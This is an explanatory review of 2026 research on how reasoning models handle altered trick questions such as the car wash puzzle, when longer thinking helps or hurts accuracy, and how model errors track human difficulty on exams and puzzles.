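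*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the usual answer influences models. It compared seven open-weight models' preference for "walk" over "drive" on trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 km. A model that fully took the purpose of the trip into account would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. But the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower by a roughly constant amount for the car wash. Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km.

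The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, preferred driving at every distance, but it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so its correct answer came mostly from a general leaning towards driving. The models had to answer without first writing a reasoning trace, so these results describe the immediate response that reasoning has to overcome.

### When the catch isn't there

A model that always answers "drive" would get full marks on the car wash question. To test whether models use the hidden requirement, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In one version the requirement applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which is light enough to carry. They tested ten models, in versions available in July 2026, seven times on each question. The table shows how often six of the models and a group of human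 raters chose the option that meets the requirement.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it also acted on the requirement in 18% of the cases where it didn't apply, so several models' high scores in the first column don't show that they have nothing left to learn. The car wash question is famous, and a model trained on discussions of it could have learned to suspect a catch, which might explain some of these errors. It can't explain most of them, because models made this mistake about as often with other kinds of requirement, such as the shop having to offer the service.

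Models still missed requirements of the car wash type, where something has to be brought along, more often than any other. On average, the ten models met these requirements 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% in the other categories. GPT-5.4 met them 47% of the time. When the trip was across the street to have new tyres fitted to the car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

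Prompts that seem to fix the problem often don't. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a structured reasoning prompt called STAR on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the model gave the correct answer, "drive", in all 100 attempts. With the same text inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model gave 0 and 6 correct answers out of 20. Only two of those six mentioned that the car had to be there.

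The study included only the version in which driving is correct, so even the perfect score doesn't show whether the model would recommend walking to buy a gift card at the same car wash. Li and colleagues tested three general prompts on both versions of their questions, with four models. The prompts were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model clearly helped, improving R1's ability to tell the two versions apart by 4 percentage points. A more specific prompt, to imagine that the most obvious object or place was missing, made R1 act on a requirement 31 percentage points more often when it didn't apply and barely changed its answers when it did.

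Models that mark answers can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a marking guide that described the hidden requirement and asked it to mark answers to both versions. When the requirement had been removed from the question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With a guide that contained only the question and its correct answer, it marked all 480 answers correctly.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* shows how poorly recent models can do on questions chosen to expose their weaknesses. Its 1,145 questions ask for help with plans that can't work, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. They also include numbers that a model might start calculating with, and models failed more often when there were more of these numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to carry out the plan 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5% and DeepSeek R1 23.8%.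 The researchers kept questions that a strong reasoning model had failed, so these scores are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests.

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they have the relevant knowledge. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but helped with the plan anyway in 44% of cases. When asked about the underlying fact on its own, models could often state it correctly. Similarly, o1 could explain the Linda problem while giving the wrong answer to the altered version.

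None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Humanity's First Exam does, but its variations keep the logic the same, so it doesn't test whether a model notices when the logic changes.

### People miss small changes too

People also answer the familiar question instead of the one they are asked. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes with a missing word and two options. In one scene, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns the stove on, and the missing word is whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". Nearly everyone correctly chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, the stove wouldn't heat it and "colder" was the better answer, but people still often chose "warmer".

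Overall, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek R1. People scored 92% on scenes like the one with the soup on the stove, where the action has its usual effect, and 79% when a small change removed that effect. In a similar pair of categories, their score fell from 88% to 70%.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain these errors. Studdiford and Lupyan had a second group of 70 people retry the questions they had got wrong, and the participants tended to make the same mistakes. Some defended their wrong answers. A few of the questions are debatable, though. Someone might assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the soup and would soon put the soup on it.

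These results make it hard to argue that missing a small change proves a model can't reason, because people miss them too. But they don't show that people would do as badly as models on altered puzzles. People's accuracy fell by 13 and 18 points, while that of the best models on RoR-Bench fell by more than 50, though the questions were different, so the drops aren't directly comparable. People also have an advantage on famous puzzles because most people have never memorised the solutions. Someone who has never heard of the 100 lockers puzzle can't answer "10" from memory, whereas a large language model has probably read the solution many times.

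The raters in Li and colleagues' study judged the same scenarios as the models, which allows a more direct comparison. They told the two versions apart better than nine of the ten models and about as well as the tenth, DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the raters had training, and the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed, which makes the human score higher than it would be on a random set. The untrained people in Wunderlich's survey did worse on the car wash question.

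## When does longer thinking make easy answers worse?

Longer thinking makes easy answers worse mainly when something in the question misleads the model, or when researchers force the model to continue long after it would have stopped. On most easy questions, the extra text uses more compute without changing the answer. Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning after it could have given its answer, whether or not the answer gets worse.

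Writing about overthinking often mixes up three claims. The first is that models waste tokens on easy questions. To support this, researchers only have to show that the model would have given the same answer sooner. The second is that long traces tend to end in wrong answers, which researchers can check by comparing the lengths of right and wrong attempts. The third and strongest is that length itself causes errors. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the length for the same question.

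Plenty of evidence shows that long thinking on easy problems is wasteful. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain. The evidence that this extra thinking causes errors is much more mixed.

### Why long traces often end in wrong answers

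A model may think longer because a question is hard for it, so accuracy can fall with length even when thinking helps. Suppose a model answers 80 questions that are easy for it, using about 500 tokens on each, and gets 78 right (97.5%). It also answers 20 that are hard for it, using about 5,000 tokens on each, and gets 12 right (60%). Accuracy is much lower on the longer responses. But suppose the model would have got only 8 of the hard questions right without thinking, and still gets those 8 right with it. Thinking then added four correct answers on the hard questions and didn't cause any of the errors.

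Models that thought more also tended to do worse in *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which tested late-2026 models on 125 visual puzzles solved by clicking and dragging, such as moving a sofa around a corner. Three of the researchers, who had not helped to build the puzzles, solved 94.1% of them and took 33 seconds on average. Among ten models, the correlation between success and the logarithm of thinking length was −0.75. GPT-6 Astra wrote 319 thinking tokens per attempt and solved 74.1%, while Kimi K3 wrote 24,015 and solved 32.0%.

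Yet raising the effort setting of a single model usually helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% of the puzzles at its lowest setting and 74.4% at its highest. From lowest to highest, GPT-6 Sol gained 24 percentage points, to 52.8%, and GPT-6 Astra gained 16, to 83.2%. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed about the same. Comparing different models makes thinking look harmful because the weaker models happened to think more.

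The relation between length and accuracy also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to the MATH-500 competition problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and was 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% right in its longest group, only a few points below its best. The groups contain different questions, so R1's drop could come entirely from harder problems. The paper interprets R1's longest traces as a sign that the model is struggling, and Qwen's as mostly unnecessary checking.

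### Several answers to the same question

Researchers can control for difficulty by comparing short and long reasoning traces for the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models. For most models, the shorter traces more often led to the right answer. This pattern was clearest on hard mathematics problems. On easier ones the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

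He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, made a similar comparison with three small Qwen3 models. Trace length hardly affected accuracy on mathematics questions that a model got right more than 75% of the time, apart from a slight drop for the longest traces. It mattered most on questions the model got right 25% to 75% of the time, where accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell for shorter or longer traces.

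That study covered only mathematics, and "easy" in it means easy for the model. A question that is trivial for people can therefore still belong to the middle group, where length matters. The car wash question would belong there for GPT-5, which got it right in seven of Wunderlich's ten repeats, but it is unclear whether length has the same effect on questions outside mathematics.

Even comparing attempts at the same question can't prove that length causes errors, because an early mistake may lead to both a long trace and a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues also found that picking the shortest of 64 traces for each question raised accuracy for most models, and they treat this as causal evidence. But picking short traces will work whenever length predicts errors, even if it doesn't cause them.

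Their other experiment is more convincing. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers, deleted an attempt the model had abandoned, and let the model continue from there. R1 reached the right answer 23.8% of the time with the last abandoned attempt deleted, compared with 9.7% when it was left in. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 27.3%. A failed attempt can therefore mislead a model even after the model abandons it, and a longer trace can contain more failed attempts. But the experiment used only traces that had gone wrong on competition problems. In successful traces, the abandoned attempts may have helped by ruling out bad ideas.

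### Asking for more thinking, or forcing it

The best evidence that longer thinking can cause errors on trivial questions is still an experiment by Gema and colleagues. Claude Opus 4 did worse at counting two objects when told to think for longer, but only when the question included misleading probabilities or code.

Effort settings are a less precise way to change thinking length. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort also affects how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies. If accuracy changes with effort, thinking length may be only part of the reason.

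Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made models think longer by adding the word "Wait" each time they tried to end their trace. They tested three small models trained on R1's traces, on problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. In every case, accuracy rose with length and then fell. In one example, it rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

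Ghosal and colleagues explain this by the spread of a model's answers. In their simplified picture, the answers follow a bell curve, and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve centred on the best one. If d is the distance between the centres and s is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is proportional to e^(−d²/2s)/√s. When d is 2, this expression is 0.14 for s = 1, 0.30 for s = 4 and 0.22 for s = 16. So when a model's typical answer is wrong, some extra spread raises the average reward because more answers land near the right one, but too much spread scatters them. When the typical answer is right, d is 0 and any extra spread lowers the average reward.

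If this account is right, forced thinking can reduce accuracy most on easy questions. The researchers confirmed that their smallest model's answers became more varied with each "Wait". But the bell curves are only an analogy, because an arithmetic answer gets no partial credit for being close.

The word used to prolong thinking also affects accuracy. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) allowed up to three forced continuations with one of the same small models. On school arithmetic, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1% and a specially trained token raised it to 83.7%, while "Critique" lowered it to 76.1%. "Wait" may suggest to a model that its answer is wrong, so the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues tests the effect of repeated doubt as well as length. Their experiment also pushes models far beyond the point where they would normally stop.

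### Cutting a trace short

The opposite approach is to cut off a reasoning trace at various points and make the model answer from what it has written so far. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six open-weight models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens, collected 16 answers at each point, and looked for the earliest point where accuracy reached its maximum.

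On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after the point where accuracy was highest. On MATH-500 the share was 78.8%, but accuracy at the end of the trace was only 1.8 percentage points below its maximum. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the share was 61.4% and accuracy ended 17.0 points below its maximum. More of the thinking was wasted on the easier set, but it appeared to do less harm there.

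Even this may overstate the harm, because the researchers picked the best point after seeing the results. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of 20 points, with 16 answers at each, the best point would score about 23 percentage points above average by chance alone. The error is much smaller when accuracy is near 100%, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, counted how often a model could have answered correctly at some point but finished with a wrong answer. They call this harmful overthinking, and call extra reasoning "verbose" if it leaves a correct answer unchanged. On questions about diagrams, harmful overthinking occurred 3.9% to 7.8% of the time in five models that reason about images. The errors came mostly from faulty logic or reinterpreting the picture, and rarely from miscalculation.

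Lucky guesses inflate this measure too. A model that guesses at random among four options ten times has a 94% chance of being right at least once. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be rarer when models write their own answers, yet the problem was more common in that case (24%) than when models chose from a list (11%). Their reply is reasonable, but the questions without a list may also have been harder.

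On the diagram questions, all five models were 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate when they reasoned than when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning made some correct answers wrong, but it corrected slightly more wrong ones. Methods that made models stop earlier cut redundant reasoning by up to half, but did not reduce the reasoning that made correct answers wrong.

### When the first guess is wrong

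A model's first guess may help explain why it keeps thinking about a simple question. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and checks its work more often if its reasoning disagrees with that guess. In one example, R1's immediate answer to the strawberry question is "2". When it reasons, it spells out the word and counts three r's, but then writes "Wait" and starts checking again.

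Dang and colleagues measured the guess by having each model answer 64 times without reasoning, then comparing these answers with the one it gave after reasoning. The table shows their results for questions in Chinese about counting letters in words. The last two columns split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the final answer.

| | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Tokens, guesses closer | Tokens, guesses further away |
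|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 557 | 736 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 716 | 866 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 944 | 1,229 |

The models wrote 21% to 32% more when their guesses were further off. They reached a first answer in about the same number of tokens either way, so the extra text came from checking rather than from the counting being harder.

Dang and colleagues then tested two interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt once the model had reached an answer in its trace. This removed about a third of the remaining text in letter counting and barely changed accuracy, which fell from 93.8% to 93.2% with English questions and from 73.4% to 72.9% with Chinese ones. Most of that checking was evidently unnecessary, but it was not causing errors. The deletion may have shortened the traces simply because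 the model no longer had a question to check against.

For the second intervention, they changed the guess. They trained the model on 50 statements of a wrong answer to a question, then asked that question. Compared with training on wrong answers to other questions, this lengthened the reasoning from 356 to 455 tokens and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. For questions where the original guesses had been poor, training on the right answer shortened the reasoning from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

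This experiment reproduces the misleading length curve under controlled conditions. Planting a wrong guess makes the trace longer and the answer less accurate, so length and errors rise together even if the additional tokens do no harm. The experiment also shows that an error can begin before the model writes any reasoning.

Models don't always recover from an early mistake. Ding and colleagues examined 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models and found that the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps in 68% of them. The models questioned the mistake at least once in 89% of the attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 36 attempts (12%), a model worked out the correct solution and then returned to its first belief. The models often supported that belief by describing details that were not on the screen, and did so more in longer traces. These figures understate how well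 models correct themselves, because the sample includes only failed attempts and a model that corrected its mistake in time would usually have succeeded.

### Simple puzzles and *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), reports one of the best-known findings about overthinking. The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek R1 with the non-reasoning model V3, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take at least seven moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum.

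On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. On puzzles with up to four disks, Claude often found the right solution early in its trace and then explored wrong ones.

The advantage of the ordinary models on small puzzles may not be real. Shojaee and colleagues used 25 samples per model at each size, so a score of 25 against 23 could easily be chance. In one comparison, they gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and counted whether at least one attempt succeeded. Ordinary models write less, so they get more attempts. The researchers also report comparable or better results for ordinary models in plain accuracy, but the safest conclusion is that thinking added little on these puzzles.

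Most of the criticism concerns the large puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the apparent collapse partly reflected limits on how much a model can write, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Neither objection applies to a three-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes seven moves. The comment's third objection, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, does apply to small puzzles, which are not always easy for models or people. Claude solved five-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost perfectly but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11.

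### The risk of thinking too little

Telling models to think less can cause the opposite problem, underthinking. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) uses this term for models that find a promising idea and drop it too early. A model that jumps from idea to idea can do this even in a long trace.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions from 72 subject areas and on difficult reasoning tasks. No model did well on both, and methods that improved scores on one set often lowered them on the other. The scores account for how much a model thinks, so a poor score on the simple questions can reflect wasted tokens rather than wrong answers.

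Dang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on short solutions. Its accuracy at letter counting rose from 73.4% to 78.9%, but it solved 15 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, down from 19. The four-problem drop could be chance, though it fits the pattern in *OptimalThinkingBench*.

He and colleagues found that a simple reward for short answers could backfire. A Qwen3 model trained this way wrote less at first but later wrote more, mostly because its wrong answers grew longer. A different reward worked better. It favoured short traces only on questions where the shorter half of the model's attempts was more accurate, and long traces where the longer half was. One model used up to 37% fewer tokens after this training.

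### Models that choose their own thinking length

Many models of 2026 adjust how much they think to the request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude does this based on the request's complexity and may answer a simple factual question without any reasoning trace. Developers can influence this with the effort setting. At the default, "high", Claude almost always thinks. At "medium" it may skip thinking on simple questions, and at "low" it skips thinking on simple tasks where speed matters most.

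The evidence that letting a model choose when to think saves tokens is stronger than the evidence that it prevents errors. *When2Think* (2026) trained a model to choose between thinking and answering directly. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the model got 95.8% right and used 619 tokens on average, compared with 1,199 for an R1-based model. It chose to think on about 20% of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) suggests that a similar method reduced errors caused by overthinking on simple questions about documents, but did not separate those errors from others. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* states that letting Claude choose works better than a fixed thinking budget, but gives no results for easy questions.

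Ding and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that models make fewer errors when they choose how long to think. GPT-6 Astra thought 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter of their puzzles as on the easiest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two other models thought at most 1.07 times as much. Across the ten models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.82 with success rate. But stronger models may be better both at solving puzzles and at judging their difficulty. To show that choosing how long to think prevents errors, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without that choice on easy questions.

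A model that skips thinking on easy questions has to recognise which ones are easy. If it judges by how simple a question looks, it may skip thinking that it needs. For example, GPT-5.4 needed reasoning to correctly count the w's in "waspbewwy", even though the question looks easy.

### Where longer thinking helps

Even on tasks that people find easy, some reasoning often helps a lot. R1 nearly doubled its accuracy at counting letters when it reasoned. Ding and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of four models, and three of them solved many more puzzles at the highest setting. The gains are less certain for other visual tasks, since Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

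The effect of thinking also depends on the type of instruction. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking helped them follow instructions that required planning but made them worse at instructions that required precision. Final answers were longer on average with thinking on, which left more room for small mistakes, but this explained only part of the decline. The length of the reasoning trace did not explain the decline.

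Longer thinking helps most clearly on hard problems with many steps. On the 2024 mathematics competition problems used by Dang and colleagues, R1 solved 3.3% without reasoning and 76.7% with it. Additional checking can help even after a model has finished. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took completed traces for olympiad-level problems and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." Both models tested then gave more correct answers.

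## Do reasoning models fail where humans struggle?

On written exam questions, reasoning models tend to fail where people struggle, but the relationship is weak. The studies that measured it included few questions that nearly everyone gets right, so they provide little evidence about those.

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model fails more often on the problems that humans find harder. With perfect concordance, a user could find the level at which a model starts to fail and trust it with everything easier. Most researchers estimate concordance by correlating human and model errors across questions. Others group the questions by how many people answered them correctly and compare a model's accuracy across groups. Researchers can also check whether models choose the same wrong options as people.

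A high correlation between human difficulty and model error doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable on easy questions. Suppose a model's error rate rises steadily from 20% on the group of questions humans find easiest to 40% on the group they find hardest. The rank correlation across groups is 1, but the model still gets a fifth of the easiest questions wrong.

### No safe range of easy questions

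Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) used a stricter measure in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. A model scores highest if it answers everything correctly up to some level of difficulty and fails everything beyond it. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text, with 15 prompts for each item. They gave each item a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on a survey of how hard people expected such items to be.

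Accuracy fell as tasks got harder for humans, so human expectations did predict where models would fail. But the larger models and those trained to follow instructions still made errors on even the easiest tasks. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium or hard items. The models trained to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw models, but their accuracy followed difficulty for humans less closely.

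Some of the "easy" items in this study were not very easy. Unscrambling "efe" (the answer is "fee") has a difficulty score of 18, meaning people expected the average person to fail 18% of the time. A sample science question about shining a light through a diamond scores 37, and the three sample geography questions all score above 90. The lack of a safe difficulty range is therefore better evidence about addition than about geography. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques, and noted that these might behave differently.

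### Ten years of Korean exam questions

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares reasoning models' performance with human difficulty that was measured rather than assumed. It collects 664 mathematics problems from the Korean university entrance exam, set between 2014 and 2025. For 339 of these, an educational platform had published the share of examinees who answered incorrectly, based on data from hundreds of thousands of people. All 339 are worth 3 or 4 points, because the platform doesn't publish error rates for 2-point questions.

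At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on these problems, missing about two of 339. GPT-5.1 scored 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.6%. When those two models had to answer immediately, without any working, they scored 8.8% and 13.3%.

Models with reasoning were, on average, less accurate on problems that more examinees missed. They solved 83% of the problems that up to half of examinees missed, 70% of those that 51% to 75% missed, and 59% of those that more than 75% missed. The relation was much weaker for individual problems. Human error rates accounted for 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy across problems when the models answered without reasoning (a correlation of about 0.52 between human and model errors), and 18% when they answered with it (about 0.42).

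Reasoning probably weakened the relation partly because it removed so many errors. Two mistakes in 339 are too few to show much of a pattern. Park and colleagues also fitted a line for each model relating its errors to human errors. With reasoning, the slope rose from 0.44 to 0.88 points of model error per point of human error for a small Qwen model, but fell from 0.74 to 0.14 for GPT-5.1.

The directions are plausible, but the figures for GPT-5.1 can't be right. A fitted line of this kind passes through the point where both error rates are at their averages, and the average human error rate on the 339 problems can't be above 70%. At 70%, the published line predicts an error rate of 0.4% for GPT-5.1, but its measured rate was 6.8%.

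### What extra reasoning fixed and spoiled

Reasoning helped models solve some of the hardest problems. At least 93% of examinees had failed each of 23 of them, and Qwen3-VL-32B solved none of these when it had to answer immediately. It solved nine when the prompt let it write out its working. A version of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason also solved nine, so working through the steps mattered more than size on these problems.

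The higher reasoning setting also led models to fail some easier problems. Park and colleagues looked at 204 problems that fewer than 60% of examinees had missed. Qwen3-VL-32B usually got 11 of them right at the lower setting but usually got them wrong at the higher one. The same was true of 7 problems for Qwen3-30B and 4 for gpt-oss-120b.

On one question that 38% of examinees had missed, gpt-oss-120b gave the correct answer, 4, after 576 tokens at the lower reasoning effort setting. At the higher setting, it wrote 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and gave a wrong answer, either 4√13 or 16, in all five runs. Another model used an advanced function on a textbook problem that only 24% of examinees had missed.

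These losses were small, and different training explains some of them. For the two Qwen models, the higher setting was a separately trained reasoning version. With the same network in both settings, each model lost only three problems. Models could also sometimes work through a problem at the lower setting, where the correct answers in the published examples took between 576 and about 3,600 tokens, so the comparison is closer to one between shorter and longer reasoning, as in other experiments on overthinking. The published examples are not trivial for people either, since between 32% and 58% of examinees missed them.

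### Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain

Park and colleagues summarise where reasoning helps with a metric called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG). For each problem, they check whether the model fails more often than people do. Let H be the share of hard problems (at least 76% of examinees wrong) on which it does, and E the same share for easy problems (at most 50% wrong), leaving out ties. Then

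DRG = (H without reasoning − H with reasoning) − (E without reasoning − E with reasoning).

Suppose reasoning lowers H from 50% to 10% and E from 90% to 70%. DRG is then (50 − 10) − (90 − 70), or +20 percentage points, because reasoning has helped more on the hard problems, relative to people. But the model is still worse than people on 70% of the easy problems and only 10% of the hard ones, which is the opposite of failing where humans struggle.

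By the formula, a positive DRG means only that reasoning removed more of the model's disadvantage on hard problems than on easy ones. A high DRG therefore doesn't mean high concordance. The introduction to *KCSAT-ML* suggests otherwise by describing a model with a DRG of +18 as failing where humans fail, and one with −4 as failing on what humans find easy.

The comparison with people is also much stricter on easy problems. If 90% of examinees failed a problem, a model that fails it in four of five attempts does better than they did. If only 10% failed it, a model that fails once in five attempts does worse.

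DRG does distinguish between models with similar scores. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored 94.1% and 93.2% at their highest settings, but their DRGs were −4.0 and +18.0. Across 22 model families, the correlation between DRG and accuracy was only 0.34. Park and colleagues calculate DRG at the first reasoning setting but found that it changed little at higher ones.

### Everyday explanations and scrambled code

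The strongest agreement between models and people comes from a test of abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for an observation. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 160 short stories to 120 people and eight models, seven of them reasoning models. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and afterwards "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants chose between two explanations: that Alec's phone rang during a performance, which is the better explanation, and that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

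After adjusting for item length, the share of models that answered an item correctly had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 85% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 49% of the time on items that at least three quarters of them got wrong. The correlation is high partly because averaging over eight models removes some of the noise in each one's answers. For DeepSeek R1 alone, it was 0.53.

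Some of the agreement may come from bad questions. A score of 49% on two-option questions is about what people would get by guessing. If an official answer is wrong or debatable, sensible people and good models will both "fail" the item, which raises the correlation even though neither found it difficult. Arthur also drew the items from a set that its creators had filtered to make the right answer harder to pick out, so few of them are likely to be trivial.

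Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, found weaker agreement on obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read. They used 20 short functions, each in an original version and four obfuscated ones. Some obfuscated versions had meaningless or misleading names, and others had a rearranged order of execution. Models and 50 computer science students had to predict the output.

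| | Type | Correlation with human accuracy | Model accuracy across versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Reasoning | 0.47 | 3–6% |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 0.37 | 52–64% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reasoning | 0.36 | 33–45% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning | 0.30 | 5–6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Coding | 0.10 | 9–13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.08 | 12–23% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Coding | 0.02 | 10–13% |

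All four reasoning models had clear correlations with human accuracy, and the other three models had almost none. This suggests that reasoning training makes a model's difficulties more like people's, but differences in the models' makers, sizes and ages could also explain the result. Two of the reasoning models were right only about 5% of the time, so their correlations depend on which few problems they solved. The human figures are also rough, because the published percentages are consistent with a total of 600 answers, or about six for each version of each function.

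None of this code was trivial for the students, who averaged 40% on the original versions and 31% on the most heavily obfuscated ones. With misleading names, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 Qwen 7B fell from 64% to 52%, while the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40% to 56%. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely less on names. But the students' percentages are consistent with 17 correct answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, so their improvement could be due to chance.

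### An exam where models seem to fail at random

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark, LogiEval, has 6,235 questions from law school, business school, civil service and other exams. Seven reasoning models from early 2025 scored between 79% and 81% overall. In a comparison with human results, the models got 86% right at a level where only 18% of people succeeded, and 0% at a level where 63% did.

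| People who answered correctly | Models' accuracy | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 86% | 7 |
| 31% | 0% | 7 |
| 41% | 100% | 7 |
| 63% | 0% | 7 |
| 85% | 100% | 7 |

The samples are far too small for such a strong claim. Liu and colleagues don't explain whether 7 is the number of questions at each level or the number of models. If it is the number of models, each row could describe a single question, and a wrong answer key could produce a 0%. Even with seven separate questions, the paper's own interval allows a true accuracy of up to 35% when no answers are correct. The table also covers only five levels of human accuracy, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why they chose them.

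*Human-Aligned Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, found the usual pattern in similar questions. It collected 9,794 questions from Chinese civil service exams, with human accuracy rates from online practice platforms. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, answered correctly.

| People who answered correctly | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
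|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 43 | 55 | 66 | 74 | 89 |
| Definitions | 38 | 67 | 84 | 89 | 96 |
| Logical judgement | 24 | 62 | 76 | 87 | 95 |
| Visual patterns | 45 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 36 |

On all three kinds of written question, accuracy rose steadily as the questions got easier for people. The other models, with and without reasoning training, mostly showed the same pattern. The isolated zeros in LogiEval are therefore more likely to come from a few odd questions than from a general failure on questions of medium difficulty.

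The visual questions are an exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 36% right in the group that at least 80% of people could do, which is not much better than guessing if there are four options. Its 45% in the hardest group appears to be 10 correct answers out of 22, which is too few questions to tell us much. When a model can barely do a task, how hard people find a question can't predict much about whether the model will get it right.

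Qiu and colleagues also found that models were more likely to choose people's most common wrong answer on harder questions than on easier ones. This may be because hard questions contain more tempting wrong options, while errors on easy questions are more random. If so, people would find it harder to predict both when a model will get an easy question wrong and which wrong answer it will give.

### Missing "papa"

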